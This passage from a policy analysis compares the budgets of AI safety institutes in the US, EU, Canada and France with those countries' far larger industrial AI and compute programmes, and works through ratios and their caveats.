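Some of the July total may not be new money, because agencies can contribute to the mission by redirecting research budgets they already have. In his 2027 request, for example, the president proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, and concentrating what was left on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission. The foundation is the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, so under this plan spending on Genesis could rise while the government spent much less on science. The House proposed $7 billion for the foundation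 and the Senate committee $8.83 billion.

Companies contribute too, mostly in kind. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed agreements to work with the Energy Department on the mission. The agreements make joint projects possible but do not commit companies to paying a stated sum. In other partnerships with the department, chip companies help finance supercomputers at its laboratories and share their use. One with AMD, from October 2025, is worth about $1 billion in combined public and private money. Several of the signatories also develop the models that CAISI tests and give it access to them.

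Genesis is closer to CAISI than the CHIPS Act is, in that Genesis and CAISI both pay mainly for researchers and computing. But Genesis is a science program, and much of its work, such as research on fusion energy and new materials, could justify public funding even without AI. The Energy Department also tests AI models for nuclear and other risks, and CAISI's budget does not include the cost of that testing.

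### The ratios

CAISI's $10 million budget for 2026 is 0.026% of the full $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and 0.13% of the one-fifth ($7.8 billion) that might count as AI spending. Both percentages compare one year of CAISI's money with five years of chip subsidies. Spread evenly over those five years, the $7.8 billion comes to $1.56 billion a year.

| CAISI's $10 million, enacted for 2026, against | Sum | CAISI as a percentage | Ratio |
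|---|---|---|---|
| All CHIPS manufacturing incentives, 2022 to 2026 | $39 billion | 0.026% | 3,900 to 1 |
| One-fifth of the incentives, as AI spending | $7.8 billion | 0.13% | 780 to 1 |
| One-fifth of the incentives, averaged over five years | $1.56 billion | 0.64% | 156 to 1 |
| One-fifth of the incentives provided for 2026 alone | $1 billion | 1% | 100 to 1 |
| The Energy Department's AI money in the July 2025 law | $150 million | 6.7% | 15 to 1 |

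The fourth row is the best of the CHIPS comparisons because both sums were enacted for the same year. It leaves out the tax credit, whose yearly cost is uncertain, and assumes that a fifth of the money supports AI. If the true share were two-thirds, the ratio would be about 330 to 1.

The Genesis comparison uses $150 million, the only part of the mission's early funding that clearly came from a new law. That money was available for about 15 months, so a strict yearly figure would be $120 million and the ratio 12 to 1. The comparison understates the mission's size by late 2026, because agencies have committed much more from their general research budgets. The July total of $5 billion would make the ratio 500 to 1 if agencies spent it all in one year and 100 to 1 if they spread it over five.

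The CHIPS Act's yearly portions have ended, so its manufacturing program will receive no new appropriation in fiscal year 2027 unless Congress adds more. CAISI will receive some millions of dollars even if Congress rejects the president's increase. The safety institute will therefore receive more newly enacted money than the chip program that year, although companies will continue to collect billions of dollars that Congress approved in 2022.

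## The European Union: a regulator's resources beside InvestAI and the AI gigafactories

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the American safety institute lacks, but its budget is harder to determine than the institute's yearly budget. Commentators usually quote €46.5 million, the sum for setting up the whole office in 2024, including the staff who promote AI. The EU's industrial program, InvestAI, has a target of €200 billion, most of which is private money that companies have only pledged.

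### What the AI Office's money pays for

The AI Office is part of the digital department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. One works on AI safety and another on regulation and compliance. The other four promote or apply AI, covering research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science.

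The AI Office also supports plans such as the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which encourages businesses, especially smaller ones, to adopt AI. Unlike Britain, the Commission kept such work in the same body as safety, so comparing the AI Office's budget with an industrial program's means counting some industrial spending on both sides.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand information,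 test models itself and impose sanctions, while national authorities enforce many of the act's other rules.

Enforcement takes lawyers and investigators as well as testers, but the law also requires developers to assess and document their models' risks at their own expense. No public budget includes that spending. The AI Office may therefore get more safety work for each euro than an institute that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, provided it has enough experts to check what they submit.

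### €46.5 million and about 140 people

The Commission took the set-up money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for projects such as supercomputing and cybersecurity, so total EU spending did not rise. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported that Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the money would be redistributed and wanted assurances that the office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it did not expect additional financing in the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027.

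Staff numbers are more recent than the set-up budget and easier to interpret. In 2024 the Commission planned to staff the AI Office with about 100 people, 80 recruited externally and 20 transferred from its own departments. In a 2026 parliamentary answer, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By comparison, AISI had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

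The AI Office is still growing. In November 2025, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire another 53 people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The 38 may be among the 53. Figures of about 100 may refer to the size planned for the whole office in 2024. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

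Money is only one obstacle to hiring them, and a bigger budget would not change the pay scales or the rule that applicants must be EU citizens. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described job postings with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, which are good by academic standards but far below what frontier developers pay. Recruitment also takes months, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. At least two employees left for AISI in 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until the summer of 2026.

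The €46.5 million in set-up money probably does not pay for all 140 staff. At an assumed €150,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost €21 million a year. The set-up money would cover that for a little over two years, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. Other parts of the Commission's budget probably pay much of the payroll, as they already did for the staff it transferred.

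### What the €200 billion consists of

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. She welcomed a €150 billion pledge from the European AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 110 organisations, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens, led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. She said the EU could "top up by EUR 50 billion".

*From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the think tank Open Future, found that neither the Commission nor the companies had published details of how they would distribute the €150 billion. In their pledge letter, the companies urged the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act by two years, including the obligations on general-purpose models. Warso and Keseru read the pledge as conditional on lighter regulation. If they are right, some of the industrial funding in this comparison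 depends on weakening the law that the AI Office enforces. EU negotiators agreed on amendments to the act in May 2026, but the AI Office still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models that August.

Subtracting the private pledge leaves €50 billion, which is still not a budget line. InvestAI was to include a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training advanced models. In December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum with the European Investment Bank and its subsidiary for smaller firms, but the memorandum did not set each party's contribution. In April 2026 the Commission was still working out the fund's structure and had raised no private capital for it.

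The fund's name can also mislead readers. Warso and Keseru use "InvestAI Facility" for the €20 billion, but *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), EDRi's summary of the study that Open Future wrote for a network of digital rights groups, uses it for the €50 billion.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU already supports smaller sites called AI factories, which are public supercomputers adapted for AI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools EU, national and some private money, had selected 19 AI factories and 13 regional access points by October 2025. The Commission aimed for up to €10 billion of public and private investment in supercomputing and AI factories between 2021 and 2027.

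The gigafactory plan provides for up to another €10 billion of EU and national funding, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), and officials expect this to attract €20 billion of private investment. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU invited consortia to build and operate the gigafactories (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform says the call is for at least seven sites, while Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, says up to seven.

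| Source of the €30 billion | Sum | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Available in the 2021–2027 budget |
| EU, second phase | €4 billion | Adoption of the next long-term budget |
| Participating countries | About €5 billion | National budgets and the choice of sites |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Whether consortia can raise it |

About half of the €10 billion for AI gigafactories is supposed to come from national governments, and only €1 billion of the EU's half is available under its present budget. The Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the EU was offering the whole amount. Some of the €1 billion comes from an existing program. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Programme amended to accelerate the Commission’s digital ambitions* (2025) added gigafactories to the spending plans of the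 same fund that paid to set up the AI Office.

The national half is uncertain in a different way. EuroHPC JU explained before the call that a country promising money for a gigafactory on its own territory owes nothing if EuroHPC selects no site there, though it may choose to support one elsewhere. Governments could therefore end up paying less than the total they promised.

#### Buying computing time in advance

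Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and national governments will commit to buying computing time once a site is running, rather than paying directly for construction. The consortium building the site has to finance the building and the chips itself, but it can show lenders that it already has a customer.

The EU's purchases from each site cannot exceed 17% of the cost of that site's computing infrastructure, and participating countries must at least match those purchases. The EU can therefore spend its full €5 billion only if the sites' computing infrastructure costs at least about €29 billion in total. That would require nearly all of the €30 billion to go into computing infrastructure, or the sites to cost more than planned.

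The call has two lots. According to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*, the second lot is for three smaller projects, which would receive €200 million in the first phase and €800 million in the second phase. If those sums are EU money, €4 billion remains for the larger sites.

The EU gets computing time in return, which European researchers and companies could use, so the net cost may be less than the price. But if few of them want the time, the EU will have paid for idle machines. Open Future doubts that European demand will be enough to make the sites profitable. The rules allow large foreign cloud companies to be major customers in the early years, although one purpose of the gigafactories is to make Europe less dependent on them. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with three American suppliers, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure access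 to hardware.

#### What happened to the 12 November deadline

Interest had seemed strong at first. The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries.

In October 2026, the organisers moved the call's deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported, three weeks before the original deadline, that they had received no bids. Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so this is weak evidence that nobody wanted to take part.

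On 5 November, they postponed the deadline for the larger sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to finish their national budget procedures and submit financial commitments. So the national half of the public money was not fully in place more than three months after the announcement. Bids for the smaller sites were still due on 3 December, and anyone who had already submitted or drafted a bid for either lot had to enter it again.

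Some companies were still preparing to bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 November that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton had formed a consortium. The Commission originally planned to decide the awards by early 2027 and start construction that year, according to a timetable reproduced by CDE Almería. That schedule now looks optimistic for the larger sites.

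### Can anyone check the investment figures?

In a study published in June 2026, Warso and Keseru examined whether outsiders can trace the money behind the EU's AI announcements. They reviewed public and commercial databases, checking each one's coverage, the quality and currency of its data, and whether users could download the data in bulk. They included EU programs in the 2021–2027 budget and private investment in European AI companies, but not spending from national budgets. Because they assessed the available records and did not audit payments, the study cannot show whether anyone misspent money.

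Warso and Keseru concluded that outsiders can only partly trace the funding. Announcements combine legal spending limits, guarantees, investment targets and private pledges, and sometimes present old money as new. In 2018, for example, the Commission set a goal of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI from two EU programs. They found that it later announced the same amount again, from the same programs, as a milestone of the Apply AI Strategy.

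The EU also has no common label for AI spending. The Digital Europe Programme has a budget line called "Artificial Intelligence", but the categories for regional development funds and the European Investment Bank's project database do not include AI. A researcher has to search project descriptions for keywords, which misses some AI projects and picks up others only loosely related to AI.

Private investment is even harder to check, partly because databases use different definitions of an AI company. When Warso and Keseru searched for European AI companies founded since 2020, Crunchbase returned 8,036 and Dealroom 13,361. Full access to such databases can cost €20,000 to €100,000 a year.

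The European Court of Auditors recommended in 2024 that the Commission label AI support consistently across all EU spending. The Commission refused, citing the cost and administrative burden, and said its existing indicators were sufficient and it did not need performance targets specific to AI. National governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, supported the Commission.

The Commission's objection has some merit, because AI is often a small part of a larger software or research project, and officials would have to decide how much of each project to count as AI. But the EU's research database already uses machine learning to sort projects by subject, and staff review the results. A similar system could produce rough estimates for other programs at moderate cost. Open Future campaigns for more transparency, so it has an interest in finding too little, but anyone can check most of what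 the study reports about the databases.

The study's conclusion overstates how much of the €200 billion is legally committed. It gives €4.12 billion, about 2%, but that is the limit on the EU's whole contribution to EuroHPC, including ordinary supercomputers, as the study explains earlier. The limit was already €3.08 billion in 2021, more than three years before InvestAI. It has since risen by €1.04 billion, close to the €1 billion available for the first phase of the gigafactories. On that basis, the EU had legally provided for about 0.5% of the €200 billion.

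### The ratios

The AI Office's €46.5 million is about 0.02% of €200 billion and about 0.5% of €10 billion. A writer can make the EU's commitment to safety look twenty times as large by choosing the smaller total.

| The program figure | Sum | Stage | AI Office's €46.5 million | Safety unit's share, €13.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI's target | €200 billion | Announced | 0.02% | 0.007% |
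| The EU's promised part of it | €50 billion | Announced | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| The gigafactory plan, with private money | €30 billion | Announced | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| EU and national money for gigafactories | €10 billion | Announced | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| The EU's part | €5 billion | Announced | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| EU money available up to 2027 | €1 billion | Enacted | 4.7% | 1.3% |

As with the EU's Chips Act, the AI Office's funding is best compared with the sums that come from the EU's own budget, here €5 billion and €1 billion. The €1 billion is the safer figure to use until the EU adopts its next long-term budget.

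The last column counts only the safety unit. The Commission's figures do not include a separate budget for the unit, so its spending is estimated from its share of the staff, 40 out of 140. The result is about €13.3 million, which multiplies the ratio of industrial to safety spending by 3.5. The estimate is rough because it applies 2026 staffing to 2024 money, and because testers may need more computing than their colleagues.

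Counting only the safety unit is probably too strict, because compliance staff who make a developer reduce a model's risks are doing safety work even if they never test a model themselves. But the whole office includes people who promote AI in health care and robotics, so counting all of it would be too generous. The best figure for safety is between €13.3 million and €46.5 million, and narrowing that range would require knowing the size of the compliance unit.

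The set-up budget has no dates, so a yearly comparison has to use staff costs. At the assumed €150,000 per person, the whole office costs €21 million a year and the safety unit €6 million. The €1 billion for gigafactories, divided between 2026 and 2027, is €500 million a year, which is 24 times the cost of the office and 83 times the cost of the safety unit. If the EU also approves the further €4 billion and spreads the full €5 billion over the nine years to 2034, the multiples are similar, at 26 and 93.

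These ratios leave out the AI factories. Adding EuroHPC's earlier €3.08 billion, spread over seven years, would raise the EU's computing funding to about €940 million a year, 45 times the cost of the office and 157 times that of the safety unit. Those higher ratios somewhat overstate the AI program's funding, because scientists also use the supercomputers for work such as climate modelling.

Comparing actual payments would give a very different result for 2026, when the EU almost certainly spent more on its safety unit than on computing time from gigafactories. The AI Office paid salaries all year, but the EU will start buying computing time only when the gigafactories are running, and construction was not due to begin before 2027.

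## Canada: safety and compute money from the same budget

Canada announced its safety institute and its compute program in one package, with funding for both over the same five years. The institute's C$50 million was 2.5% of the C$2 billion for compute. The sums announced since then are harder to compare because the government has mixed new money with old.

### The 2024 package

In April 2024, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced C$2.4 billion for AI from the coming federal budget (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). The official list from ISED, the federal industry department, has the same five items that Geist criticised at the time, and they add up to exactly C$2.4 billion. Some accounts group them differently. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024) lists C$350 million for adoption, which combines the money for start-ups, small businesses and worker training.

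Data Center Dynamics' *Canadian government launches Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* reports that the C$2 billion covers five years from 2024–25. The institute's C$50 million also covers five years, so the yearly averages are C$400 million and C$10 million.

Canada's figures do not need most of the conversion steps used for other countries. The C$2 billion for compute is all federal money, so there is no private investment to subtract, and it does not include the institute's budget. But both budgets are plans that Parliament still has to fund each year, and some of the compute money may take forms that cost the state less than a grant.

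Part of the gap exists because Canada had spent so little on compute before. Its 2021 budget set aside only C$40 million for computing capacity, and in 2024 it had less public computing infrastructure than any other G7 country, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024*. The C$2 billion was partly meant to catch up, so the 2.5% doesn't show how Canada would divide its money in an ordinary year.

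### What the compute money buys

The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) set an upper limit for each of three uses. Later announcements raised two of those limits.

| Use | 2024 plan | Added since | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data centres | Up to C$700 million | None identified | C$700 million |
| Public supercomputers | Up to C$1 billion | About C$126 million | C$1,126 million |
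| Access fund for companies | Up to C$300 million | C$700 million | C$1,000 million |
| All compute | Up to C$2 billion | About C$826 million | C$2,826 million |

The data-centre money goes through a competition, the AI Compute Challenge. Companies, consortia and university-industry partnerships propose projects that add capacity specifically for AI. The projects must also offer affordable compute and help keep Canadian AI companies in the country, according to an OECD summary. The public money is for a new AI supercomputer and a smaller secure facility, among other things.

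The access fund is the part of the program most like a safety institute's budget. It doesn't build anything, but helps small and medium-sized companies pay for computing time, which is an ongoing expense like an institute's payroll. The fund's original C$300 million was six times the institute's C$50 million, a much smaller gap than 40 to 1.

#### Awards so far

The government has awarded the money slowly. In December 2024 it announced up to C$240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, to buy compute at a new Canadian data centre. It opened the access fund to applications in June 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). A year later, it had announced C$66 million from the fund for 44 businesses, according to the technology news site BetaKit (Riehl, 2026). That is an average of C$1.5 million per business and 22% of the fund's original limit.

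The awards to Cohere and the 44 businesses total C$306 million, about 15% of the C$2 billion, and companies usually receive such money in instalments. In June 2026 the government was still finalising partnerships for large data centres. It planned to have the public supercomputer built by 2031, but the five-year period in the 2024 budget ends in March 2029. The government will therefore probably spend some of the compute money later than it first planned.

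Comparing actual payments would narrow the gap. If the institute spent C$20 million in its first two years and companies received the whole C$306 million in the same period, the ratio would be about 15 to 1.

### How the institute divides its C$50 million

The government opened the institute in November 2024, seven months after announcing it. It gave research roles to two organisations (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). CIFAR, a research charity that has coordinated Canada's national AI strategy since 2017, runs a program for university scientists. The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, works on projects that serve government priorities.

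CIFAR's grants fund research on subjects ranging from how courts can recognise evidence fabricated by AI to how language models treat speakers of different dialects. The institute and CIFAR also support the Alignment Project, the grant scheme that AISI runs in Britain. Only some of this work resembles AISI's own testing of advanced models, so the C$50 million overstates what Canada spends on such tests.

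The money would not pay for many testers. If, for example, half of it went to CIFAR, C$5 million a year would be left for work inside government. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, or about C$500,000 at the exchange rate of early June 2026. The government could then employ about ten people, with nothing left for computing.

The Canadian institute and the American centre share the initials CAISI, and Canadian reporters usually write Canadian dollars with a plain dollar sign. Readers can easily misread a headline about "$50 million for CAISI" as American funding.

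### The 2025 budget and the 2026 strategy

Canada's November 2025 budget included C$925.6 million for "sovereign public AI infrastructure", according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). Most of this money was not new. *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget*, from the Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, found that almost 90% of the budget's direct AI funding came from existing money, including C$800 million announced for public compute in 2024 (the post misprints this figure as billions).

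Subtracting the C$800 million leaves about C$126 million of new compute money. Adding that to the original C$2 billion lowers the institute's share from 2.5% to 2.4%. Adding the whole C$925.6 million would wrongly put the share at 1.7%, a fall of almost a third.

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the government promised another C$50 million for the safety institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. The other measures in the strategy's chapter on protecting Canadians, such as a certificate for trustworthy AI products and new privacy laws, have no stated budget.

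Press reports put the whole strategy at about C$2.3 billion. The items that the government presented as new investments come to slightly more:

| Item in the June 2026 strategy | Sum, announced |
|---|---|
| Expansion of the compute access fund | C$700 million |
| Regional programs for AI adoption and commercialisation | C$500 million |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, partly for buying shares in AI companies | C$500 million |
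| Health projects and health data | C$400 million |
| Commercialising research at the national AI institutes | C$130 million |
| Safety institute | C$50 million |
| Support for artists and other creators | C$50 million |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren | C$30 million |
| Total | C$2,360 million |

The total leaves out C$500 million in small-business financing from a state-owned development bank and several sums the government had announced in the 2025 budget. The strategy combines old and new measures, as Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) observed.

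The C$50 million for safety appears to be in addition to the same amount promised in 2024. The government wrote that it would "expand the capabilities" of the institute, and Riehl described the money as topping up the institute's funding. If so, the institute has now been promised C$100 million in all.

#### Autumn 2026

In October the government announced C$500 million for AI investment, according to MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026). The June strategy already included C$500 million each for the regional programs, the growth fund and the development bank's financing. The October announcement probably launched one of these, so it is safer not to count it again.

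The 5 November budget included C$1 billion to bring AI into federal departments and services, while the government was cutting the public service by 10% by 2029 (Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). This is only loosely industrial spending because it pays for the government's own use of AI, although Canadian companies may win some of the contracts.

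Finance Canada's *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), the safety chapter of the same budget, mentions the safe use of AI among the government's current work. Its opening list of new measures covers defence, online safety and disaster preparedness, but not the safety institute. June's C$50 million is therefore the best figure for new safety money in 2026.

### The share since 2024

| Comparison | Safety institute | Compared with | Institute as a percentage |
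|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 budget, compute only | C$50 million | C$2,000 million | 2.5% |
| 2024 budget, whole AI package | C$50 million | C$2,400 million | 2.1% |
| 2026 strategy, compute only | C$50 million | C$700 million | 7.1% |
| 2026 strategy, all new items | C$50 million | C$2,360 million | 2.1% |
| All compute announced since 2024 | C$100 million | C$2,826 million | 3.5% |
| Both packages and the new compute money of 2025 | C$100 million | C$4,886 million | 2.0% |
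| The same, with C$1 billion for AI in government | C$100 million | C$5,886 million | 1.7% |

The institute's budget has risen from 2.5% to 3.5% of compute funding, but it has stayed at about 2% of all AI funding, or fallen slightly if AI in government is included. The results differ because compute fell from 83% of the 2024 package to 30% of the 2026 strategy, which put more into adoption, health and start-ups. Comparing the institute's budget with compute alone summarized Canadian priorities well in 2024, but comparing it with the whole package now does so better.

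If the C$50 million of June 2026 were only a repeat of the 2024 money, the institute's share of all compute would be 1.8%.

The new safety money also has no stated time period. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes the strategy as a five-year plan. If the institute receives the C$50 million evenly over five years from April 2026, it will have C$20 million a year until March 2029, when the original funding ends, and C$10 million a year after that. To keep the staff hired with the extra money, the government would have to find more funding by then.

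Private money could soon make the Canadian comparison as difficult as the European one. The government wants to use its own computing needs, and those of industry, to attract investors to large new data centres. The proposed partnerships would provide 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030 and could grow to 2.3 gigawatts, with investment in the "tens of billions". Even if investment reached only C$20 billion, the institute's C$100 million would equal just 0.5% of it. Most of the investment would be private, and the government has not said how much would be federal.

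### What officials and researchers say about the balance

Canadian officials argue, as British ministers do, that safety helps growth. The government wrote in the strategy that "trust is not a brake on innovation" and cited a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. In 2024–25, 12% of Canadian businesses used AI, and the government wants 60% to do so by 2034. If distrust is holding businesses back, an institute that publishes credible tests could be worth far more to the economy than it costs.

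The strategy also contains evidence against this argument. Among firms that had not adopted AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. Better safety testing would not change their minds, though the regional adoption programs might. Distrust may matter more among the public than among businesses, since half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

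People at the research institutes, some of which receive the funding, have mostly welcomed it. CIFAR said it was pleased with the 2024 package and later became one of the safety institute's two research partners. After the 2026 strategy, Valérie Pisano, who runs the Montreal institute Mila, stressed keeping talented researchers in Canada and turning their work into social and economic benefits (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The strategy gives the national AI institutes C$130 million to commercialise research, 2.6 times the new money for safety.

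Critics of the strategy have focused on missing rules more than on the size of the institute's budget. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) pointed out this gap on the day of the launch. CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* reported that the government had given no further detail on laws to prevent harm from AI, and that unions wanted more protection for workers whose jobs are at risk.

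Before the institute opened, University of Toronto researcher Sarah Rosa noted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* that Britain's voluntary approach had persuaded few companies to share their models. She suggested offering companies incentives to take part, building partnerships across government, and possibly giving the institute power to demand access to models or block unsafe ones before release. She thought the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament, could provide these powers. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and the 2026 strategy doubles the institute's announced funding without proposing either power.

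## France: an institute without its own budget beside €109 billion of investment pledges

France launched INESIA, its AI safety institute made up of four agencies, on 31 January 2025 and announced €109 billion of AI investment less than two weeks later. Foreign investors pledged most of that sum for data centres. INESIA has no budget of its own, so a ratio of investment to institute budget would mean little, but France's public spending on AI allows a rough comparison.

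### Four agencies and two supervisors

The four members are Inria (computing research), ANSSI (cybersecurity), LNE (the national measurement laboratory) and PEReN (the economy ministry's digital regulation experts). According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, two bodies steer the institute: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which includes ANSSI, and the economy ministry's business directorate (DGE).

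A government press kit, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), called INESIA a first in Europe, although Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier.

The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) lists €36 million for INESIA in France 2030, the state's investment plan for new technologies. But by 30 June 2025, the government had not chosen an agency to manage the money, and had not committed or paid any of it. Because INESIA is not a legal entity, it cannot normally employ people or sign contracts, so someone else has to spend the money on its behalf.

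Some of the €36 million may have begun to be paid out in September 2026, when Inria launched a €13.5 million France 2030 research program on testing the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). If the program is part of the €36 million, €22.5 million remains, but it could also be funded separately.

INESIA does not appear to have its own staff either. In December 2026, ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* still described it as a group of researchers and engineers from the four members and gave no headcount or budget.

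### What INESIA has published

INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). That was 22 months after its launch. ANSSI lists four subjects:

- how far AI models can help attack a computer system
- the same question for AI agents
- what sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models share
- how models respond to competing narratives in public debate

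The list resembles AISI's first one, but does not include loss of human control as a separate subject.

The main publication is a technical report on cybersecurity by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN. It starts from the fact that advanced models can analyse source code and carry out complex technical tasks, abilities that could also help defenders find weaknesses quickly. According to Marchive (2026) in *IA et sécurité*, INESIA concluded that frontier models speed up automated attacks.

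The results are meant to support enforcement of the EU's AI Act, detection of foreign disinformation, and government advice on using AI agents safely. For 2027, INESIA plans to improve its testing methods, build French expertise in adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and work more closely with foreign institutes. ANSSI does not say how much the staff time and computing for these plans will cost.

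### What makes up the €109 billion

President Emmanuel Macron announced the €109 billion around the Paris AI summit, where the EU also presented InvestAI. A summit speech published by Vie publique, a government information site, described the whole sum as private investment, foreign and French. Reuters listed some of the pledges at the time, and the Tunisian business magazine Managers reported what several of them would fund.

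| Investor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, through its fund MGX | Up to €50 billion | An AI campus with a capacity of one gigawatt |
| Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager | €20 billion by 2030 | AI projects, including €15 billion for data centres |
| Amazon | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure |
| Others, including the American asset manager Apollo | About €33 billion | Mostly data centres and computing |
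| Total | €109 billion | |

The fourth row is the remainder, assuming the total includes the maximum Emirati sum and all of Amazon's €6 billion. The Emirates and Brookfield together account for 64% of the total. If the Emirates invested only half of their maximum, the total would fall to €84 billion.

Some of the pledges repeated earlier ones. Amazon had pledged €1.2 billion of its €6 billion in May 2024 at Choose France, the government's annual summit for foreign investors.

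#### The state's part

The state is also involved in at least one of the largest projects. In May 2025 its investment bank, Bpifrance, formed a joint venture with MGX, the French AI developer Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia to build an AI campus near Paris, according to École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). A complete figure for the public share would include any money Bpifrance puts into the campus.

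The government's own new measures were small by comparison. In February 2025 it also announced a third phase of its national AI strategy, which it filled in over the following months. The measures for which the Cour des comptes gives a price add up to €335 million:

| Measure in the third phase | Sum | Already in earlier plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious AI projects in strategic industries | €100 million | No |
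| French cloud services for AI | €100 million | Yes |
| Public and private computing capacity | €70 million | Yes |
| Research and teaching posts | €40 million | Yes, postponed from the second phase |
| New chip technology | €25 million | No |

Only €125 million of the €335 million was new. The full amount equals 0.3% of the €109 billion in pledges, though it leaves out Bpifrance's investments and any help with land or grid connections.

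#### What investors had built by late 2026

The government does not appear to have published a running total of contracts signed or money spent. The clearest signs of progress are the joint venture near Paris, with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, and the sites investors have chosen. Brookfield has named two in northern France, one near Cambrai and one at Escaudain, according to Euronext. MGX and Bpifrance were still due to select a second site, worth about €7.5 billion. Investors choose sites well before they spend most of the money, so they had probably spent only a small part of the €109 billion.

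At a later Choose France summit, Brookfield raised its pledge to €30 billion, the Japanese investor SoftBank promised an initial €45 billion, and the cloud company Nebius promised more than €8 billion. If none of this new money was in the original €109 billion, pledges now total at least €172 billion. A ratio based on pledges would then have risen by more than half without any change in what the French state spends on industry or safety.

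The pledges also seem to cover different things. SoftBank's €45 billion would fund 3.1 gigawatts, or about €15 billion per gigawatt. Nebius's plan comes to roughly €33 billion per gigawatt and the Emirati one to €50 billion. Some investors may be counting the AI chips, which are often the most expensive part of a data centre, while others count only the buildings and power supply.

The Cour des comptes' review of the first phase of the AI strategy also gives reason for caution. It found that the announced amounts of private funding had kept changing and had no rigorous method behind them, and it could not establish a reliable figure.

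### What the French state spends on AI

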